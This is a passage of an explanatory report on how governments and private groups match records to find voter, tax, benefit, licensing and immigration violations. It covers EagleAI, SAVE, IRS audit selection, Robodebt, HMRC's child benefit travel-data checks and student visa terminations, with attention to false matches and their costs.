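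Private groups now do similar matching. Rick Richards developed EagleAI and its successor, ELLY, which combine personal data with name matching to mark voter registrations as suspicious. Citizens can use the tools to challenge registrations in bulk. The advocacy group American Oversight opposes these tools and is suing the Justice Department for records about them. Its article *Watchdog Sues DOJ for Records* reports that the elections board of Cobb County, Georgia, dismissed 99.84% of the challenges based on EagleAI in 2024, citing data errors. The elections director of nearby Cherokee County tested ELLY in 2026 and called its voting history data "consistently incorrect".

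Neither finding measures how often ELLY joins records from different people, since a board can reject a challenge for other reasons and a correctly matched file can contain a wrong voting history. It is also uncertain whether the federal government uses ELLY. An associate of Richards said on a podcast in October 2026 that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security were using it, and Richards did not contradict him. American Oversight says it is unclear whether ELLY was the basis for Homeland Security's claim in July that 250,000 noncitizens had registered to vote in four states.

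### Language models as matchers

Language models may help where older programs fail. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) explains that programs that compare spelling treat a name in another script, an abbreviation or an entry in the wrong field as a mismatch. It adds that the older methods work for records on people, because names are usually similar enough across files and birth dates informative enough. *EnsembleLink* (2026) presents a method that uses pretrained text models smaller than those behind chatbots and needs no examples of correct matches to learn from. In tests on names of people, cities, organisations and political parties, it matched or outperformed existing tools.

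Building a file one record at a time risks letting in more false matches as the file grows. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked six language models whether a new record belonged with a set of records already linked to a French company. They kept the new record the same and varied how many correct records the model saw. When the models saw sixteen correct records instead of one, the rate at which they wrongly accepted records of similarly named companies rose by between 13.5 and 32.3 percentage points. The models became only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones, so most of the change came from a greater tendency to accept records. One false match also made the models more likely to accept the wrong company's other records.

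The effect did not appear with Czech and Bulgarian records in which a full address already identified the company. In some of the difficult cases, five of the models found more true matches, with no detectable loss of precision, when the threshold was set using examples with known answers. Han and colleagues tested company records, and records of people may be easier or harder to match. If the effect carries over to people, the longest files would be the most likely to include a stranger's records, and those are the files that someone searching for violations would most want to build.

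### Federal files since March 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate "information silos" by sharing and consolidating unclassified records to find waste and fraud. The administration has since joined several sets of records that agencies used to keep apart, though courts have stopped some of the projects.

The largest example concerns citizenship. Homeland Security has long run SAVE, a system agencies use to check whether applicants for benefits are citizens. ProPublica reported that the department added Social Security data on hundreds of millions more people, and that states could then check voters in bulk by Social Security number for the first time. According to AP's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026), at least 25 states used SAVE on their voter rolls after April 2025 and ran at least 67 million registrations through it.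 *Judge says Trump can’t use Social Security data for voter roll purges* (Sneed, 2026) reported that the Justice Department has also been trying to collect every state's full voter file to compare with SAVE.

Searching by Social Security number should produce far fewer false matches than Crosscheck's use of names and birth dates did, but the information in the matched file can still be wrong. An immigrant who got her number before becoming a citizen may still be listed as a foreigner in Social Security's files, so even a correct match can wrongly mark her as an illegal voter. Lawyers for the groups that sued over SAVE argued that naturalised citizens were especially likely to be affected by such errors.

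On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for those groups and halted the expanded system. She found that Congress had prohibited this kind of centralised collection and that the agencies had used citizenship data "they knew to be unreliable". Homeland Security's general counsel responded that the left was fighting to stop the administration from solving a problem that the left claimed did not exist.

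A similar dispute arose over tax records. In August 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for data on nearly 1.3 million taxpayers, and the IRS matched more than 47,000, or under 4%. Many of the others may never have filed a return, or ICE's details may have been too poor to identify them. FedScoop's *Court blocks IRS from sharing taxpayer addresses with ICE* reports that Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly stopped the IRS from passing on addresses that November. FedScoop's *Federal judge blocks ICE from using IRS taxpayer data in enforcement* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Indira Talwani barred ICE from using the data it had already received, partly because the policy could "significantly raise the risk of misidentification". The government had already appealed the November ruling, which stayed in force during the appeal.

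The administration has lost some cases, but a judge allowed ICE to use data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, while a lawsuit continued. *Trump's Chilling Weaponization of Confidential Government Records*, a critical opinion column published by The Bulwark in January 2026, describes the ruling. It also quotes a former chief data officer at a federal child welfare agency, who said she had resigned partly over the matching of immigrant children's records with a national employment database.

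Agencies can also buy records that a company has already joined. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell them databases that connect people's past addresses, phone numbers, vehicles, property and relatives. Buying such a database saves an agency much of the work of linking records, but the agency also gets the seller's mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw signs of this in the national voter file they used, whose supplier had filled in some missing birth dates from commercial sources. They left seven states out of their main analysis because suspiciously many voters there shared a name, birth date and address, many of them probably fathers and sons. In four of those states, more than half of the birth dates had come from commercial sources.

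## How tax authorities find discrepancies

Most of the files that tax authorities compare carry a taxpayer number, which avoids much of the trouble of telling apart people who share a name or birth date. The authorities look for discrepancies mainly by comparing tax returns with reports from employers and banks, checking outside records such as property registers and aerial photographs, and using statistical models to estimate which returns are most likely to be wrong.

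### Comparing returns with third-party reports

A third-party report is information about a person that someone else sends to an authority. In the United States, employers report wages on Form W-2, and banks report interest on Form 1099. The IRS's Automated Underreporter program compares these forms with people's tax returns. When the figures differ, the IRS may propose a change to the person's tax, typically in a letter called a CP2000 notice (Taxgirl, 2026).

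Suppose a bank reports that it paid a woman $600 in interest, but her tax return shows none. The IRS's matching program flags the difference. An examiner may first check whether she entered the interest on the wrong line. If she didn't, the IRS writes to her with the tax it thinks she owes ($132 at a 22% rate), plus interest and perhaps a penalty. She can pay or reply with evidence that the notice is wrong.

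Cross-referencing records sometimes gives the wrong result. A broker may report that a man sold some old shares for $10,000 without reporting that he bought them for $9,800, so a gain of $200 looks like $10,000 of missing income. Someone may have used another person's taxpayer number to get a job, which puts the worker's wages in the other person's file. Records that cover different periods can also seem to disagree, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which checked fortnightly benefits against averaged annual income.

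Tax authorities can also use third-party reports to find people who earned money but filed no return. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2026), which audits the IRS, reviewed a recent drive to contact such people and found that the IRS had sent first notices to 4,748 taxpayers who had already filed. The mistake delayed processing of their returns.

### The Danish audit experiment

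The best evidence on how well third-party reports work comes from Denmark, where the personal number makes the reports easy to match. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both halves.

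The audits showed that people had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, compared with about 37% of self-reported income. (These figures are from an earlier version of the paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*) Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was only about 2%, and self-reported income accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion.

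Denmark's low overall rate therefore seems to result more from the reports than from unusual honesty. Some of the gap may come from differences between people, since business owners are not a random sample of Danes. But in the experiment, auditing people one year, or sending them a threatening letter the next, led them to declare more self-reported income, so at least some of them had been holding back income they could have declared.

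A matching program can find only what someone else has recorded. Where the records are good, people rarely leave income out because they know the authority already has the figure, so the program finds little. Most evasion involves income that nobody else has reported, which a faster program comparing the same records would not detect. The 37% also excludes any cash that the Danish auditors missed.

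If the teacher who rented out her spare room had an American bank account, the bank would normally report her interest to the IRS but not her tenant's payments, so the Automated Underreporter program would not detect the rent. A search of her full bank statements could reveal it. The claim that AI could find minor violations depends on that kind of access, which goes well beyond what the IRS routinely receives.

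### Property records and aerial photographs

Tax authorities can reduce this blind spot by collecting more records. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has used a system called Connect since about 2010. It joins tax returns to other information, such as bank interest, property purchases and online sales, and shows how people, addresses and businesses are linked. For example, it might show that a man who declares £15,000 a year has bought two flats. HMRC staff then decide whether to write to him or open an enquiry.

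If a taxpayer buys flats that seem beyond his declared income, the purchase is only a lead, because he may have inherited the money, borrowed it or saved it over many years. The authority can tell from a missing interest payment roughly how much income to add to a return, but after finding unusual spending, staff still have to find out where the money came from. That takes much longer than comparing two figures.

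Governments can also turn more businesses into third-party reporters. Since 2024 Britain has required online platforms to collect details of their sellers' and hosts' earnings and pass them to HMRC. The rules follow a model from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If the teacher lived in Britain and let her room through one of these sites, HMRC would learn about the rent. She might still owe no tax on it, because Britain exempts the first £7,500 a year from letting a furnished room in one's own home.

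France's tax authority has used aerial photographs to look for swimming pools, which raise the taxable value of a home. Software marks shapes in the images that look like pools and compares their positions with the authority's property records. Officials check the apparent pools missing from the records, then ask the owners to declare them. A trial in nine departments had found about 20,000 undeclared pools by 2022. The software also made mistakes, such as taking solar panels for pools.

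This search worked without a third-party report because the photographs took its place. They also came close to showing the violation itself, since a pool that appears in a photograph but not in the property records is probably undeclared. Few violations leave such visible evidence.

### Scoring returns for risk

Many incorrect returns don't contradict any record the authority holds. To find them, analysts can fit a statistical model to past audits, using the figures on each return and what the auditors found. The model scores each new return, and the authority audits some of those with high scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 70% of audits in the United States take place by post. In these audits, the IRS asks for evidence on a few items and generally disallows them if the taxpayer doesn't reply.

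Past audits can mislead a model because they cover only the returns that somebody chose to audit. If auditors have always concentrated on one kind of error, the data will contain many examples of it and few of the others. Unanswered letters make this worse, because an audit ends with more tax to pay when the taxpayer doesn't reply, even though nobody has confirmed a violation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in its 2024 report *Tax Enforcement* that planning audits from past results could lead the IRS to keep selecting the kinds of returns whose filers tend not to reply.

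Random audits are more representative. Between 2010 and 2014, the IRS chose roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year for research audits and checked each one almost line by line. But these audits take a lot of work and made up only about 2% of audits of returns for 2014.

The IRS has also built models that are not trained on audits. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes one for individual returns. The model uses the current year's returns to estimate how different lines usually relate to one another, then flags the returns that do not fit. Staff used to do this sorting by hand. Auditors still examine the flagged returns and decide whether anything is wrong.

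This approach avoids copying the habits of earlier auditors, but an unusual return may be correct. A family with a seriously ill child, for example, may have very high medical costs relative to its income. TIGTA found that the IRS had no established way to tell whether the models worked better than the methods they replaced, and recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and improve the models.

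IRS managers estimated that the individual model could bring in an extra $26.1 million a year in tax assessments by letting 14 employees move from sorting returns to auditing them. This figure reflects saved labour and doesn't measure whether the model picks better returns. It is also tiny compared with the $542 billion a year that the IRS thinks it loses to underreporting.

The IRS judges its choice of returns to audit partly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives only a rough measure of precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real violations, because an audit can change a bill without finding a provable violation. TIGTA described the no-change rate as high, particularly for businesses. Auditors of large partnerships may have to trace money through several layers of other partnerships to reach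 the person who owes the tax.

The IRS's use of AI has grown quickly. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* reports that GAO found 126 active uses, up from 10 in August 2022. TSCPA's *AI at the IRS*, an article for accountants, dates the larger count to June 2025. That count includes customer service and office work as well as the search for unpaid tax, and it does not measure the systems' accuracy.

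### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

Elzayn and colleagues showed how what tax authorities look for can determine whom they find. They examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and roughly 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black.

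The calculation is similar to scoring a record match. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 0.12 to 0.88. Suppose, using invented figures, that a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, that her surname is twice as common, and that Black people are four times as likely as others to live in her neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds by 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 gives a 77% probability that she is Black. As in record linkage, the method assumes that the three facts are independent once race is known, which is not quite true.

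The researchers then used these probabilities to estimate the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method counted a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one, which tends to understate the difference between the groups. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second method fitted a straight line through audit rates at different probabilities and gave a gap of 1.34 points. This is likely too high, because people with names and addresses more typical of Black Americans may also be poorer and be audited more for that reason.

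Elzayn and colleagues tested both methods on about 2.5 million taxpayers whose race they knew from North Carolina voter records. As expected, the first method underestimated the racial gap in audit rates and the second overestimated it, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. Black taxpayers were therefore 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited.

Over two-thirds of the gap came from differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. About a fifth arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audited claimants more often than other taxpayers. Software chose most audits of claimants without using race, but the IRS still audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

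To find out why, the researchers used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. Some simulations used the true errors, which no authority could know in advance, and others used a model's predictions. Each one audited 1.45% of claimants, the same share as the IRS did:

| How returns were chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
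| Largest overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreporting, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The IRS's main program for these audits was designed to find people who had claimed too much credit, often by claiming a child who did not qualify. About 27% of Black claimants had made such an error, compared with 16% of other claimants. One likely reason is that Black parents are less often married, and the rules can prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The largest amounts of unpaid tax, however, usually came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

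The IRS had a practical reason to concentrate on credits. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. In the simulations that used predictions, selecting returns by total underreporting uncovered an average of $10,164 per audit, compared with $5,952 when selecting by overclaimed credits. But nearly all the returns in the first group had substantial business income, compared with 3% in the second. On these averages, the cheaper audits would uncover about six times as much per dollar spent. With a fixed budget, the IRS would have to do far fewer audits if it switched to selecting by total underreporting.

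Missing records probably also contributed. The IRS checks whether a child qualifies using sources such as birth records and custody decisions. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that these data often lacked parents' Social Security numbers, especially those of Black and Hispanic fathers. The program therefore had less evidence that the child belonged to the claimant, and the IRS thinks this raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers. Missing records can make honest people look suspicious as well as hide violations.

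In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings. It promised far fewer postal audits of the credit and said it had already changed how its risk scores treated information about where children live. The division that handles most of these audits started 86,521 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The IRS and the Social Security Administration filled in many of the missing parental numbers, though more fathers' numbers than mothers' were still missing.

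The IRS also planned two trials of machine-learning models. One would look for all kinds of errors in credit claims, and the other, following the study's finding about large business returns, would look at business expenses. In May 2025 TIGTA reported that neither trial had produced results and that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The cut in audits should have reduced the number of Black taxpayers audited, but that does not show that the new scores make selection fairer among people who claim the credit.

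### Letters, bills and prosecutions

Tax authorities usually deal with small discrepancies by sending a letter and, if the taxpayer can't explain the difference, a bill. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the IRS resolves many returns with obvious errors without a formal audit. It corrects arithmetic, adjusts returns to match third-party reports and sends some people "soft notices" asking them to fix a possible problem themselves. It may send these when two people have claimed the same child. Even after a full audit, criminal sanctions are rare.

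The IRS can bill someone for unpaid tax much more easily than it can convict them of evasion. To correct the woman's tax on her $600 of interest, it only has to work out the right amount. To prosecute her, it would also have to prove that she left the interest out on purpose, and its lawyers and investigators would spend far more than $132 doing so.

Recent American figures show that losing staff affects human investigations more than automated letters. The trade publication CFO Brew reports that the IRS's audit and collection workforce fell from 27,217 in the 2024 fiscal year to 17,517 in January 2026. The magazine Money reports that the IRS opened 205,000 audits in fiscal 2025, down from 335,000 the year before. IRS revenue from collecting tax it had already assessed fell by only 0.4% over the same period. That revenue was 17% higher than in fiscal 2023, mainly because the IRS had resumed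 automated collection notices after pausing them on and off during the pandemic.

Better software could increase the number of letters the IRS sends without leading to many more prosecutions. In May 2025 the IRS and the Treasury prepared a notice for current and retired federal employees who had not met their tax obligations, and the IRS mailed 427,000 copies. Another TIGTA report, *Federal Employee and Retiree Trends Show Increased Tax Noncompliance*, found that about 50,000 federal civilian employees had failed to file returns for several years. TIGTA referred 122 people with eight or more unfiled returns to the IRS's criminal investigators for review, because the IRS's collection staff had not done so.

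## Checking employment, benefit, licensing, property and travel records

Benefit offices, licensing bodies and border agencies look for violations much as tax authorities do, but their records are often less suited to it. They may compare a woman's report that she earned nothing this fortnight with her annual wages, or her British address with a record of her flight out of the country.

Some comparisons need more assumptions than others. A bank's report of interest and the interest line on a tax return describe the same money in the same year, so a difference between them usually means that one is wrong. A flight out of Britain is much weaker evidence that a woman has emigrated. The agency has to assume that she boarded the plane, that its data would include her return, and that a long absence means she has moved. If one of these assumptions is wrong, an honest person looks like an offender,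 and the program will make the same mistake about everyone else in the same position.

### Wages and benefits in Australia

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on the earnings recipients report for that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government checked these reports against tax records in a scheme known as Robodebt. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the system compared the fortnightly reports with the annual income on people's tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

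The tax figure covered a whole year, but the benefit rules required a figure for each fortnight. The scheme therefore divided the year's income evenly among the 26 fortnights, a method officials called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the second half and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her income over the whole year puts it at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

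Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented.) An income of A$1,000 would cut the benefit by A$450, so the system would calculate that she had been overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. The total would be A$5,850, although she actually owes nothing.

Now suppose a man also earns A$26,000 in half a year and claims the benefit for half a year, but he claims it while he is working and reports no income. He was never entitled to any of it. Averaging treats the two of them identically:

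| | Woman who claimed after losing her job | Man who claimed while working |
|---|---|---|
| Income reported per fortnight of the claim | A$0 | A$0 |
| Actual income per fortnight of the claim | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$6,500 |

The annual figure can't distinguish between them because it doesn't show when they earned the money. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, such as those with steady part-time jobs, but not for people who move in and out of work, as many people who claim unemployment benefits do.

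Recipients could correct the average if they could show what they had earned each fortnight. But APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme pursued overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might therefore have needed payslips from a casual job that ended five years earlier.

Mortgage Business reports that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government that later set up the inquiry gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

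The Federal Court ruled Robodebt unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year. According to the published summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government also reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. In its final report, released in July 2023, the commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and that it traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money", as extracted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The New Daily reports that the inquiry also heard that officials ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal.

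Tax records could still have helped to find leads. If a man claims a benefit all year and reports A$5,000 in earnings to the benefits agency but A$26,000 to the tax office, it is reasonable to ask him about the difference. Robodebt charged people without finding out when they had earned the money.

### Pilots who claimed to be disabled

People applying for a licence often have to make statements about their health, criminal convictions or finances, and another agency may hold records on the same subject. In 2002 investigators from the US Department of Transportation and the Social Security Administration began comparing pilots' records with disability records. Pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and the investigators were looking for people who had told one agency that they were fit to fly and the other that they were too ill to work.

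They called the project Operation Safe Pilot and tried it on roughly 40,000 pilots in northern California. A 2007 congressional staff report said more than 3,000 of them held a current medical certificate while receiving Social Security benefits. Prosecutors charged about 40. Some of the others may have disclosed their condition to the aviation authorities, or had a condition that did not prevent them from flying. The staff report also blamed the small number of charges on a shortage of investigators and prosecutors, so that number is a poor measure of how many pilots had lied.

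The Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *FAA v. Cooper* describes the case of one of these pilots, Stanmore Cooper. He had received disability benefits for a year in the 1990s because of HIV, and had kept the diagnosis from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The match flagged him. FAA doctors then read both his files and concluded that the agency would not have given him a certificate if it had known. When investigators confronted him, he admitted he had hidden the diagnosis on purpose. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and was sentenced to two years' probation and a $1,000 fine.

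Cooper's case went from a match to a conviction more smoothly than most because he had signed both of the statements that conflicted. Even so, the doctors had to judge whether the illness mattered, and his confession settled the question of intent. The FAA later reviewed his medical records, including those about HIV, and gave him his licence back. By then he had a conviction for hiding a condition that no longer stopped him from flying. (The Supreme Court case was about whether he could recover damages for emotional distress after the agencies shared his records, and he lost.)

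### Borrowers who said they would live in the home

Americans who apply for a mortgage usually have to say whether they will live in the home. Lenders charge landlords and other investors more because they are more likely to stop paying when home prices fall, so an investor has a reason to lie about living there. Knowingly making a false statement to a bank to get a loan can be a federal crime, and several recent criminal referrals of American officials are based on accusations of this kind.

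In *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance* (2023), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Ronel Elul, Aaron Payne and Sebastian Tilson matched mortgage files to credit records. The mortgage files record what borrowers said about living in the home, and the credit records list their other loans and mailing address. If borrowers had promised to live in the new home but still had another mortgage, and their address had not changed to match the new home, the researchers classed them as investors who had misstated their plans.

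By this measure, borrowers who misstated their plans made up about a third of all investors. Elul and his co-authors found them in every main type of loan, both during and after the housing bubble of the 2000s. These borrowers defaulted at a rate 75% higher than that of similar investors who had told the truth.

The higher default rate suggests that the method identifies a distinct group of borrowers, not just clerical errors. If most of them had been ordinary homeowners with outdated credit files, they should have defaulted about as often as other homeowners. But a match is weaker evidence against any one borrower. A woman may buy a house intending to move in, then lose the job that was taking her there. She may fail to sell her old home, or keep having her bank statements sent to it. The offence depends on what she intended when she signed, which neither file records.

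The study is therefore good evidence of the first of the six conditions, that many people have broken a rule, in a field where few expect anyone to check. To meet the fifth condition, proof, an investigator would still need something like an email, written before the borrower signed, in which she discusses finding a tenant.

### Child Benefit and missing return flights

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit from HMRC, and claimants must generally live in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) notes that HMRC could award the benefit for a newborn and hear nothing more from the parent until the child turned 16. A family that moved abroad could therefore keep receiving it for years. HMRC had few ways to find these families, but the Home Office, which runs border control, held information on air passengers.

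In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office used the past year's airline data to pick out those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks, and sent their details back. Both departments knew that the data could not prove where anyone lived, so experienced HMRC staff looked up each person in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax system. They dropped the case if a British employer was still paying the claimant, who had then probably not emigrated. HMRC suspended payments to the 3,656 people who remained after this and some simpler checks, and asked them for evidence that they lived in Britain. It judged 61% of them ineligible.

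That result probably overstates the share who had moved, because HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply. Still, it was higher than the 50% that HMRC found in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments.

As in the search for double votes, the proportion of wrong flags depended heavily on the base rate, the share of people who have the property being searched for. HMRC judged about 2,200 of the 200,000 claimants ineligible, or 1.1%. The travel data had also flagged roughly 2,000 people who turned out to be eligible or whom the payroll check removed. They made up only about 1% of the eligible claimants in the sample, but so few families had moved abroad that almost half of the people flagged were eligible.

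The payroll check was therefore important, but when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved the check to the end of the process, after it had already suspended payments. It had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time, and the temporary workers who replaced them could not easily judge whether a payroll record showed a real job in Britain. The Home Office data also now covered five years instead of one, which nobody had planned and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

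By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them were eligible, so about 14,000 families had lost payments they were entitled to, at least temporarily. It had found 38% of the claims fraudulent or incorrect, and the rest were still open.

Many of the people flagged had come home by a route missing from the data. The Home Office had used only flight data, so people who flew out and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could seem not to have returned. So could people who flew from Northern Ireland, landed in the Republic of Ireland on the way home and drove across the border. Some of those flagged had never left. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data included people who had missed or cancelled their trips. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions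 a family who did not fly because their child had a seizure. HMRC also opened enquiries about children who were born after the supposed absence.

The letter asked claimants for return tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a summary from their doctor. A family that had never travelled would have no return ticket to send. Anyone who had gone to a country in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested. One member of parliament complained in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* that families had been "forced to prove their innocence".

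HMRC changed its approach within a few weeks. It ran a simpler version of the payroll check on the suspended claims and automatically restored 5,327 payments, 22% of those suspended. These families had lost their benefit even though HMRC's own files contained good evidence that they still worked in Britain. HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without sending documents.

These changes make it hard to tell how accurate the travel data were. The National Audit Office found that, on a comparable basis, 54% of matches were confirmed as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone confirmations, which probably let through some people who had moved. But some of the 38% may be eligible parents who never answered the letter.

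HMRC said that staff made each decision to suspend a payment and that none were automated. This is a real difference from Robodebt, but it did little to help the families, because without the payroll check staff had little other evidence to weigh against the travel data.

The auditors did not want HMRC to abandon the idea. HMRC estimated that the rollout had saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had first assumed for the year. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. The scheme restarted that March with 50 new cases a week. HMRC now checks payroll records first, includes ferries and trains, and gives people a month to reply before stopping payments.

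### Foreign students and police records

In March 2025, US immigration officials ran the names of nearly 1.3 million foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, a federal police database. Between 10 and 20 employees, helped by contractors, did the work in two to three weeks. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) records Andre Watson, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, describing the work to Judge Ana Reyes.

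The search produced over 16,000 hits. Staff then checked whether each police record belonged to the student and kept about 6,400, or 0.5% of the names searched. They sent these to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 visas and found that the other students' visas had already expired. Homeland Security then terminated students' records in SEVIS, the database that the government and universities use to track foreign students.

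A hit in the police database does not mean that someone has broken the law. The database includes dropped and dismissed charges, crime victims and missing persons, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide by the American Institute of Physics. Watson told the judge that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome, but emails in the court file suggest that nobody gave the results much thought. On April 1 Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students. The department replied in less than a day, and a Homeland Security official took 15 minutes to order every record on the list terminated.

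Akshar Patel was one of the 735. Police in Texas had stopped him for speeding and cited him for reckless driving, a misdemeanour, but the case was dismissed. He said he had told the government about it at least twice when applying to stay in the country. His SEVIS record was still later changed to list him as having failed to maintain his status. The government's lawyer conceded that this description was wrong and that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout.

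It is uncertain how many of the hits were this minor. Immigration lawyers told Michigan Public that many were traffic offences or cases that police or courts had dropped (*Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*, 2025). ThePrint reports that of 327 students whose cases the American Immigration Lawyers Association had collected, 86% had had some contact with the police, and about 33% had their cases dismissed or never prosecuted. Students who contact a lawyer are not a random sample, so the shares among all 6,400 could be different. But few of the hits can have met the government's own standard. Under the regulation that AIP quotes, a student loses status for a conviction for a violent crime that could carry more than a year in prison.

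A later review found that only 23 of the student records, about 0.4% of those sent to the State Department, had been matched to the wrong person's police record. The main problem was that officials treated a speeding ticket as grounds for making correctly identified students leave.

Judge Reyes remarked that if the government deported everyone who had been caught speeding, "there would be very few people left", which is close to claiming that almost everyone has broken some rule. Yet the search flagged only one student in 200 after checking. Far more of them must have driven too fast or crossed a road illegally at some point, but the police database contained only what the police had noticed and recorded. To find the rest, the government would have needed other records, such as location data from the students' phones.

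Dozens of students sued. Homeland Security later restored the records, but Judge Jeffrey White found that this could not undo the disruption to students' education and jobs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. He also found that universities treated a terminated record as a loss of lawful status, and that students could lose their permission to work. On May 22 he issued a nationwide order barring the government from reversing the restorations or arresting the affected students while the case continued. In August an appeals court kept the nationwide order but allowed arrests based on new information unrelated to the terminations. The case is still open. In a related case, the two sides had begun discussing by February 2026 whether they could settle their remaining disputes, according to Brigstock and Yoder's *S.Y. v. Noem*, a case summary updated that March.

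The April 25 restoration covered only the SEVIS records, and the State Department did not restore the visas. AIP adds that the department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025 and said that most of the revocations followed encounters with the police. The department has not explained whether it still relies on simple matches with the database.

### Stopping drivers whose routes look suspicious

The US Border Patrol uses travel records to pick out drivers before it has identified a violation. An Associated Press investigation, published by PBS as *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), found that the agency monitors millions of drivers through a network of cameras that read licence plates. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route.

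Border Patrol agents may then alert the local police, who pull the driver over. Officers often give a small traffic offence as the reason. AP's summary, reposted by the privacy association FIPA, lists speeding, failing to signal and a dangling air freshener. The driver may not know that an algorithm was involved. Some stops have led to searches and arrests.

Driving to a border town and back in a day is legal, and people have many innocent reasons for doing it, so the police rely on a traffic offence to justify the stop. An officer who follows a car for long enough will usually see the driver commit one. The police can therefore stop almost any driver whom the algorithm selects, without needing records of past offences. Of all the programmes, this one comes closest to what Jackson described, a prosecutor who picks the man first and then looks for the offence.

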